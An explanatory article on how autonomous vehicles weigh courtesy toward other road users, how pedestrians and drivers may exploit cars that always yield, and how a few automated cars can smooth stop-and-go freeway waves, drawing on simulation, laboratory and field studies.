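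*Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) went further by estimating courtesy separately for each driver. The researchers analysed 219 pairs of cars at two American roundabouts and one German one, with one car in each pair entering and the other already inside. They measured a driver's courtesy by how little that driver changed what the other driver would probably have done alone. Besides courtesy and self-interest, they allowed for what they call confidence, a preference for making the other driver's next move predictable.

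The researchers also simulated an entering car that followed only one of these motives:

| Motive of the entering car | Average distance between the cars | Average length of the encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Courtesy | 10.3 m | 4.4 s |
| Self-interest | 8.7 m | 4.6 s |
| Confidence | 5.7 m | 5.2 s |

The courteous car braked when the other car was level with it or closer to the point where their paths met. When the courteous car was ahead, it sped up, which left more room for the car behind. Braking then would only have made the other driver brake too.

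Courtesy was the main motive of entering drivers 49% of the time in the recordings from a roundabout with stop signs, compared with 31% at an American roundabout with yield signs and 14% at a German one. The stop signs probably explain much of the gap between 49% and 31%, since the law required those drivers to stop and the model counts stopping for the other car as courtesy. The German figure comes from 26 pairs of cars at one roundabout, which is too little evidence for the cultural difference that Wang and colleagues infer.

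Estimating each driver's motives reduced the squared error of one-second predictions by 19% for entering drivers and 3% for those inside, compared with assuming self-interest. The reduction was 60% for the most courteous drivers, but a good fit was to be expected because the researchers used the same model to identify them. Assuming that every entering driver was purely courteous made predictions 4% worse than assuming that all were selfish. People are courteous some of the time, so predictions are less accurate when they assume that drivers always are or never are.

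### The queue behind

Both formulas, in their basic form, consider one other driver. Suppose the AV that gives up 2 seconds to save someone 8 has cars behind it, and each of them also loses 2 seconds. With three cars behind, the AV and its followers lose 8 seconds between them, and the total gain is zero. If the AV counts everyone else's time in the SVO formula, the angle at which it yields rises with the length of the queue:

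| Cars behind the AV | Net seconds saved for everyone else | Net seconds saved in total | AV yields above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 14° |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 18° |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 27° |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 45° |
| 4 | 0 | −2 | never |

An AV that considers only the car waiting to join will yield at 14° however long the queue is. That driver will see it as generous, although most of the delay falls on other people. How to share such delays is partly a question of fairness, since the total delay doesn't show who has already waited longest.

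Sun and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which an AV had to use the oncoming lane to get around an obstruction while a human driver approached in that lane. The AV was courteous only to that driver, with a high weight on courtesy (λ). It waited until the human had passed, and backed up to stop the car behind it from pulling out in the meantime. The researchers note that this may not be practical on real roads, and that courtesy becomes difficult when there are many people to consider.

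### Simulated altruists

Toghi, Valiente and colleagues studied a group of courteous AVs in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021). They simulated a highway with four AVs and 20 human-driven cars, where one vehicle tried to merge from a ramp. Stopping was impossible, so a vehicle that failed to merge hit the barrier at the end of the ramp. The AVs learned by trial and error, and their reward combined their own progress with that of nearby vehicles, weighted by an SVO angle.

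Human-driven vehicles failed to merge in most runs when the AVs were selfish, but in only 12.2% of runs when all four AVs were altruistic. Typically, one altruistic AV learned to slow down and change lanes to open a gap while the others moved ahead. A balance between self-interest and altruism worked best, since both purely selfish and purely selfless AVs caused more crashes and failed merges.

A single altruist among selfish AVs achieved little, and 74.4% of merges failed. The researchers had designed the scenario so that no AV could make room alone, so this result doesn't mean that one courteous car is useless in ordinary traffic. Wang, He and Li (2026), in *When Altruism Meets Autonomy*, find a related pattern in a mathematical model of short highway sections where cars enter and leave close together. As the share of AVs rises, total delay stays level for long stretches and falls only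 at certain thresholds.

Toghi and colleagues anticipated the objection that an AV slowing to admit one car delays everyone behind it. They replied that the gaps between cars absorb some of the slowing, and that both human-driven cars and AVs travelled further on average when the AVs were altruistic. That reply is fair for their scenario, where the alternative to yielding was usually a crash. On a real ramp a driver can stop and wait, so making room would help less.

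*Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (Valiente, Toghi and colleagues, 2022) tested AVs among aggressive, moderate and conservative simulated human drivers. It also added a highway exit and gave the AVs a filter that blocked moves likely to cause an imminent collision. With four altruistic AVs, crashes occurred in 0.2% of runs among aggressive drivers and in none among conservative ones. With one altruistic and three selfish AVs, crashes occurred in 24.1% and 2.3% of runs. Altruism therefore mattered most among aggressive drivers. AVs trained among conservative drivers did badly among aggressive ones, apparently because they had learned to rely on others to make room.

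These two studies are now mainly of historical interest. They simulated human drivers with standard traffic formulas rather than recordings of real driving, and their AVs had only simple choices such as speeding up or changing lanes.

Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to route choice in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, which simulated traffic in Ingolstadt, Germany, and Provins, France. They penalised each AV for its own travel time and for the delay it caused everyone else, which they measured by rerunning the same day's traffic without that AV. The delay penalty is the courtesy cost measured against the AV's absence, except that it covers every other vehicle and gives the AV credit if its presence speeds others up.

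When selfish AVs made up 40% of the traffic in Ingolstadt, other vehicles' travel times rose by 1.7%. With the social penalty, they rose by 1.1%. The AVs' own trips were also shorter than when all of them were selfish, probably because the penalty covered the delays they caused one another. But giving other people's time more weight could slow both the AVs and the traffic as a whole. Calculating the penalty for 400 AVs over 10,000 simulated days of training would take four million extra simulations, but Psarou and colleagues got similar results by calculating it only for the AVs whose routes affected traffic most.

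### Kindness, caution and inattention

A driver who leaves a large gap may be generous, may dislike following closely, or may be looking at a phone. All three can produce the same movement, so an AV that estimates one angle will describe all three as prosocial. The reason may not matter for predicting the next second, because the gap is there either way. It matters once the AV starts to move in, because a generous driver will keep the gap open, while a distracted one may close it without noticing. The mistake could also bring back the exploitation of nervous drivers, since an AV that mistakes their fear for generosity may underestimate how much they mind.

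Valiente and colleagues point out that an aggressive driver isn't necessarily selfish, but their simulated drivers don't separate the two traits. The conservative drivers were both the most polite and the most cautious, keeping a gap of at least 3 seconds, compared with half a second for the aggressive ones.

One remedy is to estimate more than one number per driver. *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) gives each driver a set of weights for personal objectives as well as an SVO. A preference for constant speed can then explain why a driver doesn't make room, without assuming hostility. But estimating more numbers requires more evidence, and many encounters last only a few seconds. An AV could also provoke a reaction to find out whether a driver is paying attention, as Sadigh's controller did, but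 it would have to inconvenience the driver to learn how considerate to be.

### Whose seconds count for more?

Both formulas add one person's reward to another's, which makes sense only if the two are on the same scale. If an engineer doubled every number in the other driver's reward function, the AV in the earlier example would yield at 7° instead of 14°, even though nothing on the road had changed. An angle of 30° may therefore mean more courtesy in one company's software than in another's.

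In Toghi and colleagues' simulation, the bonus for a successful merge influenced training about ten times as much as the other terms. Much of the AVs' behaviour therefore depended on how highly the designers valued a successful merge, which can't be inferred from the angle alone. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) notes that researchers still lack a measure of social preference that works across driving situations.

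Counting everyone's seconds is simple and treats people equally in one sense, but it leaves out discomfort and fear, and it values a minute the same for someone on the way to a hospital as for someone out for a drive. Learning one reward function from many drivers includes more of what people care about, but it gives everyone the preferences of an average driver, so an AV using it would still take too much space from a nervous person. These errors are probably tolerable in most encounters, because the choice is often clear. If an AV at 45°, which weights both drivers equally, expects yielding to lose it 2 seconds and save the other driver 8, yielding is the right choice even if it has overestimated the other driver's gain threefold.

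### After you

Generosity can also confuse people who expect drivers to go in turn. A driver who gives up priority at a junction leaves the others unsure who goes next, and one who stops to wave a pedestrian across may hide the pedestrian from drivers in the next lane.

Mutual courtesy does little to settle who goes first. On the narrow street, two selfish drivers who can't tell their positions apart lose about 10.9 seconds between them on average. If both have an angle of 45°, each goes 18% of the time and together they lose 10.5 seconds. If both are at 90° and care only about the other's delay, each goes 9% of the time and both yield in 83% of meetings. They again lose 10.9 seconds together, but spend more of that time waiting and less of it reversing than the selfish drivers do.

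An AV can avoid this by adjusting to the other driver instead of being equally generous to everyone. Yang and colleagues found that one assertive and one accommodating player do best together. Based on this, they prompted their language models, for example, to speed up and go first if both sides were holding back early in an encounter, provided that this caused no collision. Accepting the other driver's offer is then considerate, because it saves them from waiting longer.

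## Exploitation: what people do to a car that always gives way

An AV that makes room for other people also changes what those people have reason to do. If they learn that it will always give way, they may stop giving way to it. The argument has four steps:

1. People give way to cars partly because they are afraid of being hit.
2. An AV reliably stops for anyone in its path.
3. People who know this stop giving way to it.
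4. An AV that is purely cautious therefore makes little progress.

### The crosswalk game

In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) used game theory to model encounters between pedestrians and AVs at crosswalks as a version of Chicken. Each side does best by going while the other gives way, and both do worst in a collision, but the pedestrian has far more to lose. In an earlier summary, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) observed that even when pedestrians have the right of way, on most streets they yield to cars because the driver might be drunk or looking elsewhere.

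Here is an example with invented figures. Suppose a pedestrian would lose 10 seconds by waiting, and being hit is as bad as losing a million seconds. Stepping out is worthwhile if the chance that the car fails to stop is below 1 in 100,000. If human drivers fail to stop once in 1,000 times, the risk is as bad as losing 1,000 seconds, so the pedestrian waits, even though the driver would almost always stop. If an AV fails to stop once in ten million times, the risk is only as bad as losing a tenth of a second, so the pedestrian crosses.

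*Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) finds the same contrast for cyclists. In its model, stopping is the AV's best choice whatever the cyclist does, so at equilibrium the cyclist always rides on in front of it. When the driver is human, the cyclist gives way 94% of the time, even though the driver stops 97% of the time.

Millard-Ball predicts that in dense cities, pedestrians will cross wherever they like, cyclists will ride in the middle of the lane, and AVs will be so slow that people will walk or cycle for some trips instead. AVs might also cut in front of one another, since each could count on the other to brake. According to UC Santa Cruz, where Millard-Ball did this work, the disadvantage of always yielding could also discourage people from adopting AVs.

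### When always giving way is a problem

The argument doesn't depend on fear of injury. Drivers on the narrow street yield only to avoid a delay, and their best response to an AV that always yielded would still be to go first.

A rule that AVs always yield is a workable convention when an AV meets a human driver, because the two vehicles would lose less time in total than if neither knew what the other would do. But the AV's passengers do all the waiting, and the rule fails when two AVs meet, since both would yield.

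Millard-Ball's prediction assumes that an AV has enough distance to stop, which is not always true. A car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) that takes half a second to respond and brakes at 8 m/s² needs 21.6 metres to stop. If someone steps out 15 metres ahead, it will hit them at about 37 km/h. People can therefore step in front of AVs safely on slow streets with clear views, but not on fast roads.

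How much progress the AV loses depends mostly on how crowded the street is. Suppose people arrive at random at a rate of *r* per second, all of them step out, and the AV needs *T* seconds with nobody stepping out before it can pass. Its average wait is:

(e^(*rT*) − 1)/*r* − *T*

If *T* is 5 seconds and someone arrives every 20 seconds on average, the AV waits 0.7 seconds. If someone arrives every 2 seconds, it waits 17 seconds, and if someone arrives every second, it waits 142. If half the people in that last case held back for a human driver, the driver would wait only 17 seconds. Losing other people's deference therefore adds far more delay outside a stadium than on a quiet street, where it matters little.

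### Cooperation with machines in the laboratory

People also give way because they are considerate or would feel guilty if they didn't. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) tested whether these motives extend to machines. In nine experiments, nearly 2,000 online participants played one of five games for small sums of money against either a person or an AI, and they knew which they were facing. In the main experiments, the AI cooperated about as often as people did.

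In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for themselves with nothing for the first player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, both players choose at once, and each can gain by acting selfishly if the other cooperates. In the Stag Hunt, a player who expects cooperation does best by cooperating too. In the Reciprocity game, the player who decides last does so after the other has taken a risk purely to be kind.

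| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity, last decision | 43% | 22% |

Participants expected the AI to be about as cooperative as a person, so distrust doesn't explain the difference. A wish to beat the machine doesn't explain it either. In the Stag Hunt, participants could beat the other player by acting selfishly, but only by giving up points, and the difference there was small and not statistically significant. In the Reciprocity game, people who took advantage of a kind partner felt much less guilty if that partner was an AI.

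Chicken is the closest of these games to an encounter on the road, but the evidence from it is weaker. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look for a difference in only one direction. With two-sided tests, neither the Chicken result nor the Prisoner's Dilemma result would reach the usual 5% threshold. When the team repeated Chicken with 214 people and different descriptions of the AI, more people cooperated with the AI than in the first experiment. The Trust result was much stronger and held up in a repeat experiment. It concerns players who already know that the other side has cooperated, like a driver who sees that an AV has stopped.

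Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, ran the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with those of the 604 Americans in the earlier study. In the Trust game, Japanese second players cooperated with people 66% of the time and with AI 56% of the time. Their odds of cooperating with an AI were 0.65 times their odds with a person, compared with 0.17 times for the Americans. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Japanese participants cooperated with both at almost the same rate, 41% and 42%.

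On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese participants who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average. Americans rated theirs at 0.7 after exploiting an AI and 1.5 after exploiting a person. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it observed, so it doesn't establish that people in Japan never exploit machines. It shows a difference between the countries in the Trust game, but not clearly in the Prisoner's Dilemma alone. Karpus and colleagues suggest that driverless taxis may catch on in Tokyo before New York, but acknowledge that behaviour in such games may not carry over to the street.

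Nobody benefited from the AI's points in these two games, whereas delaying a robotaxi usually delays a passenger. The 2025 paper cites research in which people shared more with a computer when they knew a person would receive its winnings. Drivers may be more considerate toward an AV with someone visible inside than toward an empty one. If they aren't, merging will be difficult for AVs. Ophelia Deroy, the senior author of the 2021 study, warned in LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that AVs nobody lets in will "create their own traffic jams on the side".

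### What driving assistance did to turn-taking

*Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) tested what happens when technology removes the danger of a collision between two people. Pairs of participants used the internet to steer small robot cars that started at opposite ends of a single-lane road. Leaving the road to make way cut a car's speed by 75%. Each participant earned up to $1.50 a round for arriving quickly, and each pair played ten rounds, so they could take turns giving way.

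Some cars had automatic braking, which stopped the car once before an obstacle and left the next move to the player. Others had automatic steering, which swerved off the road at the last moment. Fifteen pairs played under each condition:

| Assistance | One player gave way, no messages | Players took turns, no messages | Players took turns, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% of rounds | 5.3% | 24.7% |
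| Automatic braking | 48.6% | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |

Players could send only two messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" The messages helped them take turns, except when steering was automatic. Then players drove faster and rarely sent messages.

With automatic steering, players had no reason to give way. If a player drove straight at an oncoming car, at worst their own car would swerve automatically, which took no more time than choosing to swerve. Driving straight was therefore at least as good as giving way whatever the other player did, which made the game a social dilemma. Automatic braking kept the original problem but gave players more time to solve it.

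Players also seemed to keep a habit from five rounds of automatic steering. After the researchers switched it off, players gave way no more often than the researchers estimated they would have with it still on. The evidence for a lasting effect is weak because it comes from only 15 pairs. Players earned more with automatic steering even though turn-taking disappeared, because they crashed less and arrived sooner. With messages available, they earned about 65 cents a round with it and 56 cents without it.

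*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 120 pairs, compared physical robot cars with virtual ones. People reciprocated more when the cars were real, but automatic steering outweighed this effect. In both studies, the two players had the same assistance, and no car drove itself. The results support the claim that people give way less once a collision is impossible, but they don't measure how people treat an AV.

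### How people drive around AVs

The most direct road evidence comes from recordings made by Waymo's cars. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compares 706 cases in which a human driver cut in front of a Waymo with 3,172 in which one cut in front of another human driver nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of a Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of a human driver. The difference remained among cases at similar speeds.

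The two groups overlap heavily. If you picked one case from each group at random, the gap in front of the Waymo would be smaller about 57% of the time. But gaps under 5 metres were rarer in front of Waymos, at 9.1% compared with 14.4%.

Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers may be exploiting the AV, and cite as support the larger speed difference between it and the car cutting in. But most of the cars cutting in were faster than the Waymo, so they were pulling away from it and needed less room. Waymos also tend to leave more space in front of them, which the researchers acknowledge could affect the comparison.

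Experiments give mixed results. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) describes a field test in which 18 drivers accepted smaller gaps around AVs, and another in which drivers changed how they followed an AV only when they could recognise it. In the simulator study *In the driver's mind* (2024), knowing whether the oncoming car was an AV didn't affect drivers' decisions to overtake. Two earlier studies that found smaller accepted gaps at junctions had told participants how the AV would behave, while three that found no difference had not. People may take smaller gaps because of what they believe about an AV's behaviour, and the label alone may have little effect.

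That would fit how people already learn the habits of human drivers. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes residents of Rome crossing calmly through traffic that makes tourists hesitate or dash. In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) found that drivers in a simulator accelerated differently depending on whether an AV yielded, refused to yield or responded to them.

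More AVs on a road can also change traffic without changing anyone's habits. In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), a simulator study, drivers spent 28.5% of their following time at short gaps when automated trucks were few and 18.1% when they were common. The share fell because drivers were more often behind a truck, where they kept longer gaps, not because they had become more careful around automation.

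### Trusting a car or taking advantage of it

A driver who leaves 2 metres less in front of an AV may simply have learned to trust that it brakes promptly. A driver exploits the AV by claiming priority they would have given to an equally reliable human driver, at the expense of the AV's occupants. Karpus and colleagues could distinguish trust from exploitation because they recorded what participants expected as well as what they did, whereas road recordings contain only movements.

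How much a car slows after being cut off is a partial test of exploitation. In the two seconds after a cut-in, the Waymos slowed by a median of 2.4 km/h and human drivers by 1.4 km/h. Drivers may well have imposed a little more on the Waymos, but the 1 km/h difference is small and far from the gridlock that Millard-Ball describes.

People who step out in front of an AV at a crosswalk may only be exercising their legal right of way. If they used to wait because they feared that drivers would ignore that right, an AV that stops has corrected an injustice, and its lower speed is a consequence of obeying the rule.

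Some drivers also avoid AVs because they distrust them. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), a participant who had learned to recognise the AVs by colour tried to overtake them so that their speed changes would not matter. Overtaking for this reason could look like bullying on a recording.

Other people may obstruct an AV just to see what happens. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) had 27 people each cross 20 times in front of a small AV, and had to make three emergency stops. The pedestrians involved in those stops said they were deliberately testing the human operator who could stop the car, and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. They weren't trying to save time, so making the AV more assertive in ordinary encounters might not discourage them.

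### Making an AV less of a pushover

Soni and Fox were testing one possible remedy, an AV that sometimes refuses to yield. Their controller divides the paths of the car and the pedestrian into short steps. At each step, both choose to go fast or slow, and the software calculates the equilibrium. The chance of yielding rises as the car and pedestrian get closer but never reaches 100%, so the pedestrian can't rely on the car to slow down. The threat doesn't have to be a collision, because people also dislike a vehicle coming too close.

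The pedestrians behaved as if ending up in the same small patch of ground as the car were only as bad as losing 3 seconds. They had little to fear, since the car moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second and its operator could stop it. Pedestrians went first in 57% of the contested crossings, but this is weak evidence about deterrence because the experimenter started the car closer after each crossing the pedestrian won and further away after each one they lost, which pushes the results toward an even split. The study also did not compare this car with one that always yielded.

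A threat equivalent to losing 3 seconds can't deter someone who would save 10 seconds by crossing, even if the car never yields. A stronger threat to a pedestrian means a real risk of injury, which Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) rules out and a pedestrian could reasonably reject. An AV can threaten another car more safely by stopping nose to nose and delaying both. On the narrow street, the other driver would do better to yield if the AV went more than 27% of the time. But whenever both went, each would lose 20 seconds, and the AV's passengers might not want to be delayed just to teach other drivers to yield.

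Press reports in 2025 described Waymo's robotaxis as driving more assertively than before. The cut-in recordings come from a dataset released in 2021, so they can't show whether people treated the cars differently as a result. A car that takes gaps more readily also has to recognise which ones to leave alone. The robotaxi that edged toward an opening beside police cars in November 2026 failed to do so.

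Another remedy is to make AVs look like ordinary cars. The Drive's *pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* reports Millard-Ball's point that pedestrians who can't identify an AV may keep waiting. In the earlier example, a pedestrian steps out only if the chance that the car won't stop is below 1 in 100,000. If human drivers fail to stop once in 1,000 times and AVs practically always stop, pedestrians would keep waiting for unmarked AVs, in case a human was driving, until AVs made up 99% of traffic.

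Disguising AVs as human-driven cars may not work, because many carry conspicuous sensors and people can recognise them by how they drive. It also withholds information that people could use to cross safely. Karpus and colleagues raise the possibility that people who can't tell humans from machines will start treating humans as badly as they treat machines.

An AV's cameras could also record people who force it to stop, and police could fine them. Fines might deter someone who blocks a car for fun, but they would do little about ordinary cut-ins, many of which are legal. The cameras would also put people who did nothing wrong under surveillance wherever AVs drive. Millard-Ball notes that planners could instead remove crosswalks, put up fences and police jaywalking more strictly. Those measures would keep AVs moving by making walking worse. As an alternative, Millard-Ball describes giving the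 busiest streets to pedestrians and moving passenger drop-offs to the edge of the district.

Leaving more space for cut-ins may be counterproductive. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend an extra buffer of at least 2 metres, which would give the AV more time to react but also make the gap more attractive to drivers who want to cut in.

Researchers at the University of Sydney are investigating "micro pricing", in which an AV considers the costs it imposes on others when deciding whether to yield. The university suggests priority might depend on the number of people affected, so a freight AV would yield to a pedestrian, and a pedestrian would yield to a full driverless bus. People might accept this as a reason for an AV to go first, but the scheme would still need a way to get pedestrians to wait.

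### Why strangers rarely return favours

Reciprocity can do this without fines or threats when people meet repeatedly. In Shirado and colleagues' game, two players who take turns each give way half as often as two players who always swerve. The player who gives way first has to trust the other to do the same next time.

Giving way in the hope of a returned favour works only if the two drivers meet again. In the earlier example, letting someone in delays a driver by 2 seconds and saves the other driver 8, so a purely selfish driver gains only when the chance of getting the favour back is above 2/8, or 25%. That chance can easily be higher between neighbours who share a narrow street, but it almost never is between two strangers in a large city, who probably wouldn't recognise each other if they did meet again.

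Favours can also be returned indirectly, if people help those who are known for helping others. By the same calculation as before, this works only if the chance that a driver knows the other person's reputation exceeds 25%. In *Traffic Games*, a simulation of freeway traffic, this form of cooperation depends on how likely drivers are to be acquainted, and that likelihood is close to zero on a real freeway.

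Strangers do let each other in, so they must have some motive other than expecting the favor to be returned, such as consideration, guilt or a social norm. Shirado and colleagues mention the "Pittsburgh left", a local custom in which drivers let an oncoming car turn left in front of them as the light turns green. These motives seem to weaken when the other party is a machine, and Karpus and colleagues point out that a self-driving car can't give anyone an angry look.

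### One reputation for a whole fleet

People meet the same robotaxi software again and again, so when one car gives way, they learn something about every car in the fleet. A timid human driver who gives way to everyone teaches very few people to expect it, since most of them will never meet that driver again. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that Waymo was deploying driverless cars in 15 US cities, so what people learn about the cars in one city may soon be useful in another.

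The fleet can also gain from a reputation for firmness in a way that an individual driver can't. Suppose an AV on the narrow street meets a driver who is determined to go. If the AV refuses to yield, it loses 20 seconds instead of 4. If word spreads and later drivers yield to the fleet's cars, the company saves 4 seconds at each of those meetings and comes out ahead after the fourth. A human driver who will never meet those people again gets nothing back for the extra 16 seconds. A company therefore has more reason than an ordinary driver to be stubborn, even though the standoff delays its passengers and the other driver.

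A shared reputation can also become dangerously outdated. A company can change how thousands of cars behave with one software update, but people who have learned that those cars always stop will keep stepping out in front of them. If the public can't tell different companies' cars apart, a company whose AVs yield easily encourages people to test every AV, while one with more assertive AVs makes people less likely to test its rivals' timid ones.

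## Helping traffic as a whole

How a fleet drives also affects people who never encounter its cars. A driver who brakes a little too hard can force someone several hundred metres behind to stop.

### How small speed changes grow into jams

Traffic engineers call this kind of jam a stop-and-go wave. Suppose a line of cars is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and one driver briefly slows by 1 metre per second. The next driver notices slightly late and has to slow a little more to keep a safe distance. If every driver slows by 10% more than the one in front, the tenth driver back slows by 2.6 metres per second and the twenty-fifth has to stop. Cars then leave the front of the jam one at a time while others arrive at the back, so the jam moves backwards along the road.

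In light traffic, the gaps between cars absorb small changes in speed. Above a certain density, these changes grow into a stop-and-go wave. Lane changes often set off a wave, but one can form without any lane changes, ramps or obstacles, as happened when Sugiyama and colleagues had about 20 people drive round a circular track.

A car can damp a traffic wave by driving at the average speed of the traffic ahead. Suppose the car in front alternates between 20 seconds at 10 metres per second and 20 seconds at 2 metres per second. A driver who copies it has to brake and accelerate in every cycle, but would cover the same 240 metres in 40 seconds at a steady 6 metres per second. At that steady speed, the gap grows by 80 metres while the car in front is moving fast and closes again while it is moving slowly, and everyone behind can follow a car that hardly changes speed.

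### One steady car on a ring road

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, tested this on a single-lane circular track 260 metres long. They used 21 or 22 cars and told the drivers to catch up whenever a gap opened, so that they wouldn't smooth the traffic themselves. Waves appeared within three minutes in all three runs. The team then changed how one car drove. A person steered it in every run, but software controlled its speed in runs A and C. In run B, a trained driver tried to hold a speed chosen by an observer.

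| Run | Spread of speeds (standard deviation) | Fuel use | Hard braking, per car per km | Cars passing per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: software holds a set speed | −81% | −43% | 8.6 to 0.1 | +14% |
| B: trained driver holds a set speed | −50% | −22% | 9.5 to 2.3 | +10% |
| C: software estimates the average speed | −55% | −28% | 9.7 to 2.5 | −3% |

Whether the car smoothed out the wave depended on its set speed. In run A, the wave almost disappeared when the car drove at 7.5 metres per second. At 8 metres per second, the car was faster than the traffic around it and had to brake, and the wave came back.

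These figures compare the period when the wave first appeared with the best period of control in each run, so they overstate the average benefit. When the car in run A drove at 6.5 metres per second, fuel use fell by 27% and slightly fewer cars passed per hour than before. The number of cars passing per hour peaked after the team had switched the software off, so the controller may not have caused the 14% increase.

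The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It showed that one car in about 20 could smooth the flow of the rest, but only on a track where nobody could overtake or cut in. Its stop-and-go waves were also about ten times as closely packed as those on real freeways, according to Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026), in *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing*.

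### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022 the CIRCLES project, a research group led by American universities, tried the idea in morning rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. The project aimed to make freeway traffic at least 10% more energy-efficient, according to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025). It used 100 ordinary Nissans, Toyotas and Cadillacs with modified adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and slows to keep a gap from the car ahead. People steered the cars, so they were not fully autonomous.

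Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*, describe how the system worked. A central computer combined commercial traffic data, which was about three minutes old, with speed reports that the cars sent every second. It then gave each car a target speed. On 97 of the cars, a program trained by trial and error in simulation chose the speed and gap settings for the cruise control. Its reward at each moment was:

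reward = 1 − *c*₁ × acceleration² − *c*₂ × (speed − target speed)² − *c*₃ × average fuel use − *c*₄ × (1 if the gap is too small or too large, otherwise 0)

The four constants set how much each term matters. The fuel term averages over a group of vehicles, so the program scores better when it saves fuel for other drivers too.

Nice, Bunting and colleagues (2023) report in *Enabling Mixed Autonomy Traffic Control* that the cars covered 22,752 miles in five days. At most 58 cars heading into Nashville were controlling their speed at the same time. On the last morning, the fleet made up 2.0% to 2.7% of traffic across all four lanes, or 2.7% to 3.6% in the three lanes it used. Both shares are smaller than the one car in 21 (4.8%) on the ring road.

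The clearest measurement comes from one car in one traffic wave. In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) used roadside cameras to follow the traffic around a Toyota running a different controller from most of the fleet. The variance of speed was 52% lower among cars up to 600 metres behind the Toyota than among those up to 1,400 metres ahead, so the typical spread of speeds was about 30% lower. The variance was 22% lower among cars up to 1,000 metres behind, but 5% higher when the researchers included all cars up to 1,400 metres behind.

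Waves change as they travel, so some of the difference might have arisen without the Toyota. But the wave continued in a lane without a controlled car, which counts against this explanation. The result is good evidence that one car can calm the traffic around it on a real freeway, but it doesn't show the effect of the whole fleet.

Evidence on fuel is less direct. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes a field test for which Ji and colleagues list a 12% to 16% reduction in carbon dioxide, which implies the same reduction in fuel. The project calculated fuel use from vehicle movements with simplified formulas, so the result depends on how accurate those formulas are. The team also ran dozens of software versions during the week of the test, and traffic differs from one morning to the next.

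Steadier traffic doesn't always save much fuel. In *Traffic smoothing through automated vehicle control with optimal parameter selection* (2025), a different controller reduced speed oscillations by up to 47% in a line of ten vehicles but cut fuel use by no more than 2.7%. Steadier traffic may not save time either. Benjamin Seibold, one of the project's lead researchers, told Temple University that the cars "will not eliminate congestion" but would make rides steadier for everyone on the road.

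### Who pays for the gap

Ji and colleagues calculated how much fuel smoother driving could have saved on the same freeway over 40 weekday mornings in 2024. They reconstructed more than 500,000 trips from recorded traffic speeds. For each, they computed a smoother trip that took the same time and never fell more than a set distance behind the original. Falling back by up to 32 metres would have cut a car's fuel use by 6% to 11%, depending on the lane. Allowing up to 161 metres would have raised the saving only to between 10% and 14%. On the worst morning, when an accident or similar incident had closed several lanes, the potential saving was 2.5%, because no reasonable gap could absorb such severe traffic waves.

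The car that does the smoothing gets these savings, so a driver who pays for fuel has some reason to leave a slightly larger gap. But the calculation uses the whole recorded trip, including slowdowns the driver could not yet have seen. It also assumes that nobody moves into the gap. In earlier field experiments, other drivers moved into it, and impatient drivers behind followed too closely.

Suppose three cars that would otherwise have moved in behind the smoothing car take the space in front of it. At ring-road spacing, each pushes it back by about 12 metres, or 2 seconds at 6 metres per second, so its driver loses 6 seconds. Suppose also that the fuel and effort saved are worth 4 seconds to that driver, and that the smoother ride is worth 1 second to each of 20 drivers behind. The smoothing car's driver is then 2 seconds worse off, while the drivers behind gain 20 seconds in total.

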